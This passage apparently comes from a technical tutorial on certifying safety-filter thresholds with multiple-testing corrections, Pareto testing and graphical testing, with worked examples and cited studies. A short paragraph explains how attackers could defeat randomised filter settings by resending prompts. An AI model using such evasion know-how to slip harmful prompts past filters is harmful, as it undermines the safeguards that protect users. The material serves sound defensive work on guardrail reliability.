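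*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) measured the slack in a related problem, auditing how much a trained model reveals about individual records in its training data. The auditor uses a score to guess whether a record was in that data. The false-positive and false-negative rates of these guesses at a chosen threshold give a lower bound on the leak.

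The simulations covered 12 settings where the true leak was known, with 10,000 audits in each and a false bound allowed 5% of the time. When the auditor reported the threshold with the best result without correction, the bound was false in up to 19.4% of audits. With the Bonferroni correction, it was false in 0.00%. Only part of this caution comes from the correction, because even when the threshold was fixed in advance and needed no correction, the bound was false in at most 0.29% of audits.

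### Choosing on one half of the data and testing on the other

An operator can avoid the correction by choosing a setting on one part of the calibration set and testing only that setting on the rest. The test then runs at the full 5% level, however many settings the operator compared. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) points out that data splitting weakens both the choice and the test, because each uses only half of the data.

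Suppose a filter has two thresholds with 20 values each, which makes 400 settings, and the calibration set has 400 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. If the set is split evenly, the test on one half allows 4 misses in 200 harmful prompts (2.0%) and 12 false alarms in 1,000 harmless prompts (1.2%). A Bonferroni test over all 400 settings uses the whole set but allows only 5 misses in 400 (1.25%) and 18 false alarms in 2,000 (0.9%). A setting whose true rates are 2% for misses and 1% for false alarms passes the half-set test 49.8% of the time and the Bonferroni test 7.2% of the time.

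For short lists of candidates, Bonferroni does better than splitting. With up to 11 candidates, it certifies that same setting at least 60.6% of the time. At 12 candidates, it allows one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm, so the chance falls to 46.7% and splitting does better. These comparisons somewhat overstate how well splitting does, because they assume the operator picks the right setting from half of the data.

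In the running example, splitting would also usually fail. The threshold 0.5 has 11 misses and 24 false alarms in the full set, and it passes only if the half used for testing contains at most 4 of the misses and at most 12 of the false alarms. About one random split in six meets both limits. In those splits, the half used to choose the threshold has more than its share of errors, so the operator is less likely to choose 0.5.

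Dorseuil and colleagues propose a compromise for their audits. They divide the data into five parts. For each part, they choose a threshold on that part and test it on the other four at level $\delta/5$. They then keep the best of the five results. In the running example, each test would use 320 harmful prompts at the 1% level and allow 7 misses, or 2.2%. This allows a slightly higher miss rate than an even split does, and the operator gets five attempts. But the operator now chooses each threshold using only 80 harmful prompts, which typically include one or two misses at the relevant thresholds.

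They recomputed published audits, and this method was the best or second-best valid method in every experiment. They advise choosing a method before looking at the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is another form of selection.

### A bound that covers every threshold at once

Instead of paying for each candidate, an operator can use a *uniform bound*, which limits the error at all thresholds simultaneously. The best-known one is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

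$$\text{miss}(t) \;\le\; \widehat{\text{miss}}(t) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for every threshold } t,$$

where $\widehat{\text{miss}}(t)$ is the observed miss rate. The inequality applies because the miss rate, as a function of the threshold, is the share of harmful scores below that point.

The margin is the same as the Hoeffding margin for one threshold fixed in advance, however many thresholds we search. But with 400 harmful prompts, it is 6.1 percentage points, which already exceeds the 5% limit. Certifying the threshold 0.5 at its observed miss rate of 2.75% would take about 2,960 harmful prompts.

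The DKW bound's margin is the same whether the observed rate is 1% or 50%, although small rates fluctuate much less. Dorseuil and colleagues found the bound unusable at very low and very high false-positive rates, but it gave the best valid result in several of the published audits they recomputed. A safety filter with limits of 5% and 2% falls in the range where the bound is weakest.

Some uniform bounds do shrink when the error rate is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived one and tried hard to sharpen its constants. They used it to control the share of predicted labels that are wrong, but it was heavily conservative until the calibration set reached about 100,000 examples. In their simulation with 1,000 candidates, it certified nothing even at a limit of 20%, where Bonferroni succeeded. They suggest that testing a list of candidates may work better because it is an easier problem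 than bounding the error everywhere.

### What researchers have measured

The correction has blocked certification altogether in at least one recent study. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) present CovCal, a system that decides which of a language model's answers to maths problems to trust. CovCal translates candidate answers into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and tries to prove them. It accepts an answer only if three measures of how much Lean could check and prove exceed their cutoffs. They tried 125 combinations of cutoffs, with a 15% limit on the share of accepted answers that are wrong and $\delta$ at 5%.

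One study randomly split its 378 problems 20 times, each time into 76 for development, 151 for calibration and 151 for testing. Testing with a Bonferroni correction certified no combination in any of the 20 splits. Choosing one combination on the development problems and testing it once on the calibration problems led to a certification in 12.

At Bonferroni's level of 0.04%, a combination of cutoffs needs at least 49 accepted answers to pass a 15% limit, even if all of them are correct. Lean proved an answer for only 28% of the problems, or about 42 of 151. This explains the zero, since no combination could have passed on a typical partition. A single test at the 5% level needs only 19 accepted answers if all are correct.

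The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bonferroni, because only the other method used the 76 development problems. If Bonferroni had used all 227 problems, about 64 of them would have had a proof, and it might have certified something on some partitions. The 20 partitions also reuse the same 378 problems, so they are not independent experiments.

Improving the translator changed the result more than improving the correction did. When Bourigault and colleagues switched to a model specialised in Lean proofs, the share of problems for which Lean could prove an answer rose from 28% to 79%. With that model, Bonferroni succeeded in 17 of the 20 partitions and the choose-then-test rule succeeded in all 20.

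Syed and Yasaei show what the correction buys as well as what it costs. In each of 15 runs they chose a threshold below which the system silences an alarm, from 59 candidates, requiring that at most 5% of silenced alarms be genuine. They compared three ways of choosing:

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Runs that returned a threshold | Of these, within 5% on new data | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
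| Observed rate within the limit | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 82.8% |
| Exact confidence bound, no correction | 14 of 15 | 11 of 14 | 71.7% |
| Exact confidence bound, Bonferroni | 14 of 15 | 14 of 14 | 57.3% |

Requiring a confidence bound accounts for about 11 of the 25 points of lost performance, and correcting for the search accounts for the other 14. The 15 runs share one dataset, so the counts are weaker evidence than counts from 15 independent runs would be.

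Adding a second score with 15 possible cutoffs increased the list to 885 settings. The correction became stricter and the extra score didn't help, so only 11 runs returned anything and the system silenced 37.7% of false alarms. They project that certifying the 5% limit in every run would take about 2,000 labelled alarms with 59 settings and 4,000 with 885. The logarithm alone would account for about a 40% increase. The rest may come from the second score and from the coarse steps between the sample sizes they tried.

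A list can also be too short. In a stricter version of the experiment, which chose the policy on half of the calibration data and checked it on the other half, the procedure succeeded in 1 of 15 runs with 885 candidates, 7 with 30, and 1 with 3. With only three thresholds, the correction is small, but the list may not include a good one. Syed and Yasaei then used the selection half to choose how fine the list should be, which raised the number of successful runs to 8.

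With a lot of data and a loose limit, the correction hardly matters. Angelopoulos and colleagues labelled the objects in photographs from MS COCO, a standard image collection, and required that at most half of the labels be wrong on average. They used 4,000 calibration images and about 1,000 candidate thresholds, and set $\delta$ to 10%. The median image got 5 labels under Bonferroni and 6 under fixed-sequence testing. The two methods gave the same number of labels at the 75th, 90th and 99th percentiles. At the 99.9th, Bonferroni gave 24 and fixed-sequence testing gave 26.

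The difference is small because the wider margin still leaves the operator most of the limit. For a simple count of errors with a 50% limit and 4,000 examples, searching 1,000 candidates widens the margin from about 1 percentage point to 3. In the running example, by contrast, the margin for misses grows from 2 points to 4, out of a limit of only 5.

MAPIE's *Comparing FWER methods for risk control in binary classification* falls between these cases. It requires a classifier to catch at least 80% of one class, with 70% confidence, and compares 100 thresholds on 500 artificial calibration points. In terms of misses, the limit is 20%:

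| Method | Thresholds certified | Highest threshold certified | Observed miss rate there | Miss rate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 39 | 0.386 | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Holm | 40 | 0.396 | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 54 | 0.535 | 17.9% | 17.0% |

Bonferroni's chosen threshold has a miss rate little more than half the limit. Holm certifies one more threshold than Bonferroni because, after 39 rejections, it divides $\delta$ by 61 instead of 100. Naive tuning picked a threshold with a miss rate of 19.4% on the test data, which is also within the limit on this one draw, but it offers no guarantee.

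### When the penalty returns

For one threshold on one score, with limits on misses and false alarms, the operator can avoid nearly all of this loss. Testing each limit at 2.5% allows one fewer miss and two fewer false alarms than testing a single threshold fixed in advance, and adding thresholds to the list doesn't change those numbers.

The penalty applies again when the operator compares rival classifiers, because a bad threshold on one score can pass even when the bad thresholds on another fail. *ShiftGuard* compared five scores for deciding when to trust an image classifier, with 21 thresholds for each score and three calibration-set sizes, so its correction covered 315 rules. With that correction, a rule has to accept at least 171 images without a mistake to certify a 5% error rate, compared with 118 if the study had tested one score at one size. With 250 calibration images, *ShiftGuard*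 could not certify the 5% limit for two of the five scores.

An operator with several classifiers needs to correct only for the number of classifiers. Suppose there are ten, each with 100 candidate thresholds. Bonferroni over all 1,000 combinations allows 4 misses and 17 false alarms. Running a separate scan for each classifier at a tenth of the failure probability, or 0.25% for each limit, allows 8 misses and 23 false alarms. This raises the chance of certifying a threshold with a true miss rate of 2% and a true false-alarm rate of 1% from 2.9% to 46.7%.

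With measures such as precision, the share of flags that are correct, the multiple-testing penalty returns even when the operator is setting only one threshold. Precision can fall below its limit, recover and fall again as the threshold rises. Several bad thresholds may then lie far apart, and each could pass its test by luck. The operator has to correct for all the candidate thresholds, or use some of the data to learn a good order for testing them.

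Filters with several thresholds have a similar problem, because their settings have no single natural order from safe to unsafe. Each added threshold also multiplies the number of settings. Three thresholds with 20 values each make 8,000 settings, and under Bonferroni a setting could then miss at most 3 of the 400 harmful prompts and still be certified.

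## Pareto testing when the filter has several settings

Many filters in use have more than one threshold. A common design runs a fast first stage on every input and a slower, more accurate model on whatever the first stage flags. Anthropic's filter for coding commands works this way. The operator has to choose a threshold $a$ for the first score and a threshold $b$ for the second, and the pairs have no natural order from safe to unsafe. With 20 values for each threshold there are 400 settings, which makes a Bonferroni correction very strict.

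Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues proposed *Pareto testing* for problems of this kind. The method uses part of the calibration data to find a short list of promising settings and a good order for testing them. It then tests those settings in that order on the rest of the data.

### Errors in a two-stage filter

Suppose the filter flags an input only if both scores reach their thresholds. Write $m_1$ for the share of harmful inputs that the first stage lets through, and $m_2$ for the share of the remaining harmful inputs that the second stage lets through. Write $f_1$ for the share of harmless inputs that the first stage sends on, and $f_2$ for the share of those that the second stage flags. Then

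$$\text{miss}(a,b) = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2, \qquad \text{fa}(a,b) = f_1 f_2.$$

The overall miss rate can never be lower than the first stage's miss rate, $m_1$. The first stage of Anthropic's command filter missed 6.6% of dangerous commands, so if that were its true rate, no second stage could have brought the system under a 5% limit. A second stage can, however, greatly reduce false alarms. If the first stage sends on 15% of harmless inputs and the second flags 6% of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.9%.

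The first threshold also determines how much compute the filter uses. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share of inputs that reach the second stage is about $f_1$. If a second-stage check takes 50 times as much compute as a first-stage check, the average input uses as much compute as $1 + 50f_1$ first-stage checks. That is 8.5 when the first stage sends on 15% of the traffic, and 51 when it sends on everything.

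Raising either threshold can only raise the miss rate and lower the false-alarm rate. So (0.3, 0.6) has a miss rate at least as high as that of (0.2, 0.6), and a false-alarm rate no higher. But we need data to tell whether (0.2, 0.7) or (0.3, 0.6) misses more, because each is stricter at a different stage.

### The procedure

The operator divides the quantities of interest, or objectives, into two groups. *Limited* objectives have to stay under a stated limit. *Free* objectives have no limit, and the operator just wants them as low as possible. The steps are:

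1. Before looking at any scores, fix the limits, $\delta$, the list of settings and the free objectives. Randomly divide the calibration set into an ordering part and a testing part.
2. On the ordering part, measure every objective for every setting, and keep only the *Pareto frontier*. This is the set of settings for which no other setting is at least as good on every objective and better on one.
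3. Still on the ordering part, compute each frontier setting's combined p-value over the limited objectives. Sort the frontier from the smallest combined p-value to the largest.
4. On the testing part, compute fresh combined p-values and run fixed-sequence testing in that order at the full level $\delta$.
5. From the settings that passed, choose the one that does best on the free objectives.

Discarding every setting off the Pareto frontier always leaves a setting with the smallest combined p-value. For each discarded setting, some setting on the frontier has error rates at least as low, and therefore a combined p-value at least as small.

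For a filter with fixed scores, step 2 takes little computing even on a large grid. The operator runs both models once on each prompt, stores the two scores, and counts the errors for any pair of thresholds without running the models again. Some settings, such as the wording of the second model's instructions, change the scores, so each new value needs a fresh run. In that case, an optimiser that searches for the frontier without trying every setting saves a lot of computing.

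### Why the guarantee holds

The same argument applies as for split fixed-sequence testing. The testing part of the data does not affect the list or its order, so the chance of a false certificate is at most $\delta$ for every possible ordering part, and therefore also on average over all of them.

The guarantee on the two error rates holds even if the estimated frontier is wrong. A poor optimiser, or too little data for ordering the settings, only makes the procedure less likely to find a good setting.

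As in Learn-then-Test, the operator can use any data to choose among the settings that pass the tests. To make this choice, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues measure the free objectives on the testing part of the data. Pooling both parts would give a steadier estimate without weakening the guarantee.

### A small frontier with both error rates limited

This version of the running example replaces the single threshold with a two-stage filter. The limits are still 5% on misses and 2% on false alarms, and $\delta$ is 5%. The free objective is the share of traffic that the second stage checks. The operator splits the calibration set evenly, so each half has 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The example has only seven candidate settings, to keep the arithmetic short.

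On the ordering half, the setting (0.2, 0.7) makes 5 misses and 5 false alarms and sends 25% of traffic to the second stage. The setting (0.3, 0.6) makes 4 misses and 5 false alarms and sends on 15%. The first is no better on any objective, so it drops out. The other six form the frontier, here in the order of their combined p-values:

| Setting | $(a, b)$ | Sent to second stage | Ordering half: misses, false alarms | Combined p-value | Testing half: misses, false alarms | Combined p-value |
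|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.6) | 40% | 2, 7 | 0.002 | 3, 8 | 0.009 |
| B | (0.2, 0.6) | 25% | 3, 6 | 0.009 | 3, 7 | 0.009 |
| C | (0.3, 0.5) | 15% | 3, 10 | 0.010 | 4, 11 | 0.026 |
| D | (0.3, 0.6) | 15% | 4, 5 | 0.026 | 5, 6 | 0.062 |
| E | (0.4, 0.5) | 8% | 6, 6 | 0.12 | not reached | |
| F | (0.1, 0.4) | 40% | 1, 16 | 0.22 | not reached | |

On the testing half, A, B and C pass and D fails, which ends the test. Of the three settings that passed, C sends the least traffic to the second stage, so the operator deploys it. C uses as much compute per input as 8.5 first-stage checks, compared with 21 for A.

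F has the fewest misses but comes last because its combined p-value depends on the limit it is closest to breaking, which is the one on false alarms. Sorting by misses alone would have put F first, and the procedure would probably have certified nothing.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also suggest an optional second round of pruning when there are several limits. It keeps a setting only if no other setting is at least as good on both the combined p-value and the free objectives. Here that removes D, which has the same cost as C and looks riskier, and F, which has the same cost as A. The sequence becomes A, B, C, E, with cost falling at each step. D can then no longer end the test before E is tested, though E would fail anyway with 8 misses on the testing half.

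With only seven candidates, splitting the data gained nothing. C makes 7 misses and 21 false alarms in the full calibration set, so it would also be certified using Bonferroni over seven settings. If the seven had come from a grid of 400, the Bonferroni limits would be 5 misses and 18 false alarms, and only A would pass. Each input would then take the equivalent of 21 first-stage checks instead of 8.5.

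### The same settings with only misses limited

Now suppose the operator limits only the miss rate, wants as few false alarms as possible, and doesn't care how much compute the filter uses. C and E drop off the frontier, because they were on it only for using little compute. A has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than C, and B has fewer misses than E with the same number of false alarms. This leaves F, A, B and D on the frontier.

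With two objectives, each step along the frontier accepts more misses in return for fewer false alarms, so sorting the settings by miss p-value also sorts them by false alarms. F now comes first. It makes 1 miss on the testing half, A and B make 3 each, and D makes 5. The limit is 4, so testing stops at D. Of the settings that passed, B has the fewest false alarms, with 7 in the testing half, so the operator deploys it.

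The certificate for B covers only its miss rate. B's observed false-alarm rate is 0.7%, but the procedure would still have returned its best survivor if that rate had been 30%.

In this version, the operator has to split only the harmful prompts into halves, provided the harmful and harmless samples are independent of each other. The p-values use only harmful prompts, so the operator can use all 2,000 harmless prompts both to find the frontier and to make the final choice.

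### Randomising between survivors

Because all the survivors have certificates at once, the operator can also mix them. For each input, the filter picks one of the surviving settings at random with fixed probabilities $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that add up to 1. The miss rate of the mixture is

$$\sum_j w_j\,\text{miss}(\lambda_j) \;\le\; \max_j \text{miss}(\lambda_j),$$

and the same holds for false alarms. If every survivor meets its limits, so does the mixture, and the chance that some survivor doesn't is already at most $\delta$.

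Mixing two settings is useful when the best trade-off lies between them. In the first version of the example, B sends 25% of traffic to the second stage and C sends 15%. An operator whose second stage can handle 20% can use each setting half the time and get some of B's lower false-alarm rate.

Choosing between two settings at random for each input makes a safety filter vulnerable to retries. An attacker who resends a prompt gets a new draw, so a prompt that only one setting misses will get through after a few tries. Against persistent attackers, the relevant rate is the share of harmful prompts that at least one setting misses, which could be as high as 10% with two settings at the 5% limit. Choosing the setting by a fixed function of the account means that simple retries from a single account always get the same setting.

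### The original experiments

In 2022, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on a problem far from safety filtering. They wanted to make BERT, a language model from 2018, run faster without losing much accuracy. They used three thresholds to reduce computation. One dropped unimportant words from the input, another stopped the model early once its confidence in a prediction was high enough, and the third removed some of its attention heads. A grid of 20, 18 and 18 threshold values gave 6,480 configurations.

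The Pareto testing experiments used five text-classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and pairs of questions, with 3,400 to 10,000 calibration examples per task. The main experiment limited the loss of accuracy, at levels from 2.5% to 20% with $\delta$ at 10%, and set no limit on computation.

Two of the comparison methods had no valid correction for multiple testing. One chose the configuration that used the least compute while keeping the observed accuracy loss within the limit, and the other required a small p-value but did not adjust for the number of configurations tested. On matching questions to answers, the task with the most detailed plot of violations, both methods exceeded the limit in more than 10% of 100 random splits. Pareto testing and the other corrected methods did so in fewer than 10%. The uncorrected methods found configurations that used only slightly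 less compute.

Among the corrected methods, Pareto testing usually gave the fastest model. With accuracy loss limited to 5%, the average speed-ups over 10 random splits, in arithmetic operations saved, were:

| Task | Pareto testing | Order by p-value only | Graph over the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 3.00× | 2.38× | 2.89× |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 4.82× | 1.99× | 4.45× |
| Question and answer pairs (QNLI) | 1.59× | 1.50× | 1.59× |
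| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 2.18× | 2.15× | 2.16× |

The middle method also splits the data and runs fixed-sequence testing, but it sorts all the configurations by p-value and ignores their speed. Many configurations have nearly the same accuracy but very different speeds, so the sequence includes slow configurations that could fail and end the test before it reaches the fast ones. Using the Pareto frontier gave a very large gain on film reviews and a negligible gain on two of the four tasks.

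The advantage of Pareto testing also depends on which objectives are limited. With a limit on cost but not on accuracy, all three methods in the table did about equally well, and in one case sorting by p-value alone did slightly better. With limits on both accuracy loss and the share of inputs the model declined to answer, sorting by p-value alone again came close to Pareto testing. Limiting both misses and false alarms is similar, so I expect a smaller gain there than on the film reviews.

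To see whether the grid was necessary, the study also used an off-the-shelf optimiser to find the frontier. The results were reasonable with as few as 50 configurations and improved with more. The full grid did better at some limits, but it required 6,480 evaluations.

### Passing error budget between neighbouring settings

Pareto testing does not use the structure of a two-stage filter. With $a$ fixed, the filter behaves like one with a single threshold $b$, so the operator can scan upward for misses and then test false alarms once. With 20 values of $a$, there are 20 scans, and each gets a twentieth of the 5%. Splitting each share evenly between the two limits gives 0.125% per test, which allows 7 misses among 400 harmful prompts and 21 false alarms among 2,000 harmless ones. This is just enough to certify C, without setting any data aside for ordering.

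A setting with a true miss rate of 2% and a true false-alarm rate of 1% meets those allowances 29% of the time, compared with 7.2% for Bonferroni over 400 settings and 49.8% for a single test on half of the data. The 49.8% figure overstates how often Pareto testing would succeed, because every earlier setting in the sequence must also pass.

Each of the 20 scans keeps its share of $\delta$ even after it succeeds. *Sequential graphical testing* instead reallocates a successful test's share to other tests. Statisticians first used it in clinical trials with perhaps four outcomes, and Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to grids of about a million settings.

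The operator draws a graph in which each setting $i$ is a node with a budget $\delta_i$, and the budgets initially add up to $\delta$. An arrow from $i$ to $j$ has a weight $g_{ij}$, and the weights leaving a node add up to at most 1. The procedure certifies any setting $i$ whose p-value is at most its current budget $\delta_i$, then adds $\delta_i g_{ij}$ to the budget of each uncertified neighbour $j$. It also redraws the arrows to bypass the certified node, and repeats until no remaining setting passes. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first node starts with the whole budget and each node has a single arrow to the next.

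The proof resembles Holm's. If the procedure had certified every good setting and no bad ones, the bad settings' budgets would add up to at most $\delta$. Before the first false certificate, no bad setting can have a larger budget than it would in that case, because certifying a setting never lowers another setting's budget. A false certificate therefore requires some bad setting to have a p-value below a level that does not depend on the data. By the union bound, this happens with probability at most $\delta$.

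The graph determines how much power the procedure has. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two graphs for a grid of two thresholds. The *fallback* graph gives each value of the first threshold an equal share of the budget, tests the values of the second threshold in sequence, and passes the budget from each completed sequence to the next. The *Hamming* graph starts with the whole budget at the safest corner and spreads it outward. The $k+1$ settings that lie $k$ steps from that corner can each receive at most $\delta/(k+1)$, and they receive that much only if every setting before them passes.

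An experiment on rejecting foreign images used graphical testing, which broke the limits of 5% and 1% in 10% of splits, the most that $\delta$ allowed. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With the chosen settings, the filter identified more than 99% of 10,000 images from another collection as foreign. Other approaches were more powerful than the Hamming graph.

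In the same experiment, evenly spaced thresholds made a poor grid. Every foreignness score fell between 0.890 and 0.899, so only nine of the 1,000 thresholds from 0 to 1 gave different results, and the researchers had to rescale the score by hand. Spacing the thresholds by the scores' percentiles on training data would have avoided this.

One corner of the CIFAR-10 grid is certain to meet both limits, because the classifier there rejects no images and lists all ten labels for each one. It makes neither kind of error, though it is useless. A filter with limits on both misses and false alarms has no such corner, because one corner flags nearly everything and the opposite corner flags nearly nothing. A graph that starts with its whole error budget at either corner would fail its first test. Graphical testing therefore suits a filter with a limit only on misses, where the lowest pair of thresholds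 is a safe place to start.

Even with a safe start, the budget can be divided among too many settings. In the BERT experiments, the graph over the grid did well under tight limits but often fell behind as the limits loosened. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues suggest that looser limits gave it more of the grid to explore, which it did inefficiently.

For problems without an obvious graph, Angelopoulos and colleagues learned a testing order from separate data. Their example was an object detector with limits on three errors and 6,250 combinations of three thresholds. Every threshold affected all three errors. Pareto testing extends this method by adding the free objectives.

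### Later versions and uses

Farzaneh and Simeone present another variant, *reliability-graph Pareto testing*, and illustrate it by choosing prompts for a language model. It arranges the settings in a graph by their expected relative reliability, whereas ordinary Pareto testing must put them in a single sequence. The graph helps when two groups of settings are unrelated, because a failure in one group need not end the search in the other.

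Before using such a variant, an operator should check what it guarantees. Farzaneh and Simeone's framework can limit either the family-wise error rate, as Learn-then-Test does, or only the expected fraction of bad settings among the certified ones. With 20 certified settings and a 5% cap on that fraction, one bad setting would be normal, and an operator who deploys the cheapest of the 20 may well pick it.

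A recent application is closer to a safety filter than the BERT experiments were, because it limits misses. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (Rozenfeld and Laufer Goldshtein, 2026) applies Pareto testing to a system that uses 12 microphones to determine how many people are speaking and from which directions. One threshold decides whether a peak in the signal counts as a speaker. Up to three others set the size of the region in which the system places each speaker. Testing 15 values for each of four thresholds gave 50,625 settings.

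They limited the average number of missed speakers per recording to 0.1, and set the same limit for speakers who were detected but lay outside their region. They set no limits on false alarms or the size of the regions. With $\delta$ at 10%, they randomly split 1,500 simulated recordings 100 times, each time using 1,200 for calibration and 300 for evaluation.

Each limit was exceeded in 3% to 9% of the splits. The guarantee covers both limits together, but the study doesn't report the share of splits that exceeded at least one. In the worst case, the separate figures were 6% and 9%, so the joint figure is between 9% and 15%. Evaluating on 300 recordings also adds noise to this figure, so even 15% wouldn't show that the method had failed.

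The system missed an average of 0.06 to 0.07 speakers per recording, well within the limit. It also reported 0.21 to 0.35 nonexistent speakers per recording. The researchers had chosen the surviving configuration with the fewest false alarms, but they had set no limit on how many it could produce.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies settings for a language-model guardrail system with the same kind of test but without a Pareto search. The system checks a model's answer claim by claim as the model writes it. When a guardrail model classifies a claim as unsafe, the system deletes the claim and has the language model try again. The settings include how strongly the guardrail must flag a claim before the system deletes it, and how long the system may stay stuck before it changes its sampling method.

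Kang and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction over the candidate settings. In experiments with a 10% limit on average risk, every configuration they evaluated stayed under it, and stricter backtracking lowered the risk further. Pareto testing would fit this system well because it has several thresholds and decoding time is a natural free objective.

The certificate in *C-SafeGen* covers only one type of error and does not limit how often the system rewrites harmless answers. The risk it limits is the guardrail's own estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe. Harmful text that the guardrail fails to recognise adds little to this risk, so a certified risk of 10% does not mean a miss rate of 10%.

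### How Pareto testing fails

A small ordering part orders the settings badly. Suppose the operator saves data for testing by putting only 40 of the 400 harmful prompts in the ordering part. The lowest possible miss p-value, for a setting with no misses, is then $0.95^{40}$, or 0.13. Many settings will tie at the front, and some of them will be bad, because a setting with a true miss rate of 6% shows no misses in 40 prompts about 8% of the time. Neighbouring settings make nearly the same errors, so when one bad setting has no misses by chance, a group of them may move to the front together.

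The first setting matters most, because if that setting fails its test, the procedure returns nothing, however good the later settings are. In the example with even halves, a first setting with true rates of 1% for misses and 0.7% for false alarms passes about 92% of the time. A first setting with true rates of 2% and 1% passes only about half the time. Starting from two places in the order, each with half the error level, gives some protection.

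Rozenfeld and Laufer Goldshtein name the amount of data needed as a main limitation of the method. When they cut the calibration set from 1,200 recordings to 600, the limits still held, but the chosen settings became more cautious and the free objectives got worse, with slightly more false alarms and larger regions.

These failures only waste a calibration set, but adding settings after looking at the testing half can produce false certificates. In the worked example, C passes with 4 misses and D fails with 5. An operator might then try (0.3, 0.55) on the same testing half, but that setting was not in the sequence, and the operator would be choosing it based on the testing results. Five extra tries like this, each at the 5% level, could raise the chance of a false certificate by as much as 25 percentage points.

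Some versions of this mistake are harder to notice. An operator who gets an empty result may keep drawing new random splits and rerunning everything until something passes, but $\delta$ doesn't cover this search over splits. It also doesn't cover trying the version with both limits first and falling back on the version that limits only misses, unless the operator planned the fallback beforehand and divided the 5% between the two versions.

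## What to do when no threshold meets both limits

If the procedure certifies no threshold, the classifier may break at least one limit at every threshold, or a threshold may meet both limits but the calibration set is too small to show it. More data helps only in the second case, so it is worth finding out which case applies before paying for more labels.

### How far apart the scores must be

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, harmful scores follow one with mean $d$, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The error rates at threshold $t$ are then

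$$\text{miss}(t) = \Phi(t-d), \qquad \text{fa}(t) = 1-\Phi(t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. A miss rate of at most 5% requires $t \le d - 1.645$, and a false-alarm rate of at most 2% requires $t \ge 2.054$. Some threshold satisfies both only if the separation $d$ is at least 3.70. The area under the ROC curve is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, or about 0.9955 at that separation.

To get a certificate, the operator needs observed rates below the limits, which takes a better classifier. The upward scan followed by one false-alarm test, with 2.5% for each limit, allows 11 misses in 400 and 27 false alarms in 2,000. A classifier whose rates sit exactly at those levels has a separation of 4.13:

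| Harmful and harmless examples | Highest rates that pass | Separation | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 2,000 | 2.75% and 1.35% | 4.13 | 0.9983 |
| 4,000 and 20,000 | 4.3% and 1.8% | 3.81 | 0.9965 |
| Unlimited | 5% and 2% | 3.70 | 0.9955 |

Even at a separation of 4.13, the scan would certify a threshold on only about 60% of calibration sets of the smaller size, because the counts vary from set to set. Reaching 90% requires a separation of about 4.3. A classifier with a separation of 3.9 can meet both limits, but the scan would certify a threshold for it on fewer than 10% of these sets. With ten times the data, the scan would nearly always certify one.

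The required area under the curve depends on the normal model. Without that model, a classifier that meets both limits must have an area of at least $0.95 \times 0.98$, or 0.931, but the area can be as high as 0.999 even when no threshold meets both. If the area is between these values, the operator has to look at the part of the curve near the limits.

### Telling a weak classifier from a small calibration set

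A failed certification test doesn't show that a threshold exceeds either limit. To show that, the operator has to start by assuming that the threshold meets both limits, then test whether there are too many errors for that to be plausible.

A filter with a 5% miss rate has less than a 2.5% chance of missing 30 or more of 400 harmful examples, and one with a 2% false-alarm rate has less than a 2.5% chance of flagging 54 or more of 2,000 harmless examples. The operator can therefore rule out any threshold with at least 30 misses or at least 54 false alarms. If this rules out every candidate, the operator concludes that none meets both limits.

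The conclusion that no candidate meets both limits is wrong with probability at most 5%, however many candidates there are. If some candidate does meet both limits, the operator can reach this conclusion only by wrongly ruling it out. Each of the two counts leads to that error with probability at most 2.5%.

In the running example, this test rules out the thresholds 0.1 to 0.3 because of false alarms, and 0.8 and 0.9 because of misses. It does not rule out 0.4 to 0.7, which is consistent with the scan certifying 0.5.

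Under the normal model, a calibration set of this size usually shows that no threshold meets both limits if the separation is below about 3.4, and that some threshold does if the separation is above about 4.1. Between those values, the data often support neither conclusion, and the operator knows only that the classifier is close to what the limits require.

Both problems can occur together. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sets one limit on how often a language model answers unanswerable questions and another on how often it gives wrong answers. No limit on wrong answers below 50% passed certification at any model size. The study attributes this partly to having only 18 to 22 relevant examples in each certification split, but the models' accuracy also restricted which limits could pass. With 20 examples, an exact test at the 5% level certifies a 30% limit only if at most 2 answers are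 wrong, so even a fairly accurate model would often fail.

### A lower bound on false alarms

With very few harmful examples, a rule that guarantees a low miss rate must raise many false alarms even if the classifier separates the classes perfectly. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, proved a bound of this kind for systems that warn drivers and robot operators of danger. If a rule has $T$ unsafe examples and guarantees an average miss rate of at most $\epsilon$, then

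$$\text{fa} \;\ge\; 1-(1+T)\,\epsilon.$$

The $T$ unsafe scores divide the score range into $T+1$ gaps, and a new unsafe case is equally likely to fall into any of them. A rule that lets cases through in even one gap therefore misses unsafe cases at a rate of at least $1/(T+1)$. A lower miss rate requires sometimes issuing a warning regardless of the score. If the rule uses the scores with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise always warns, its miss rate is at least $\gamma/(T+1)$ and its false-alarm rate is at least $1-\gamma$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

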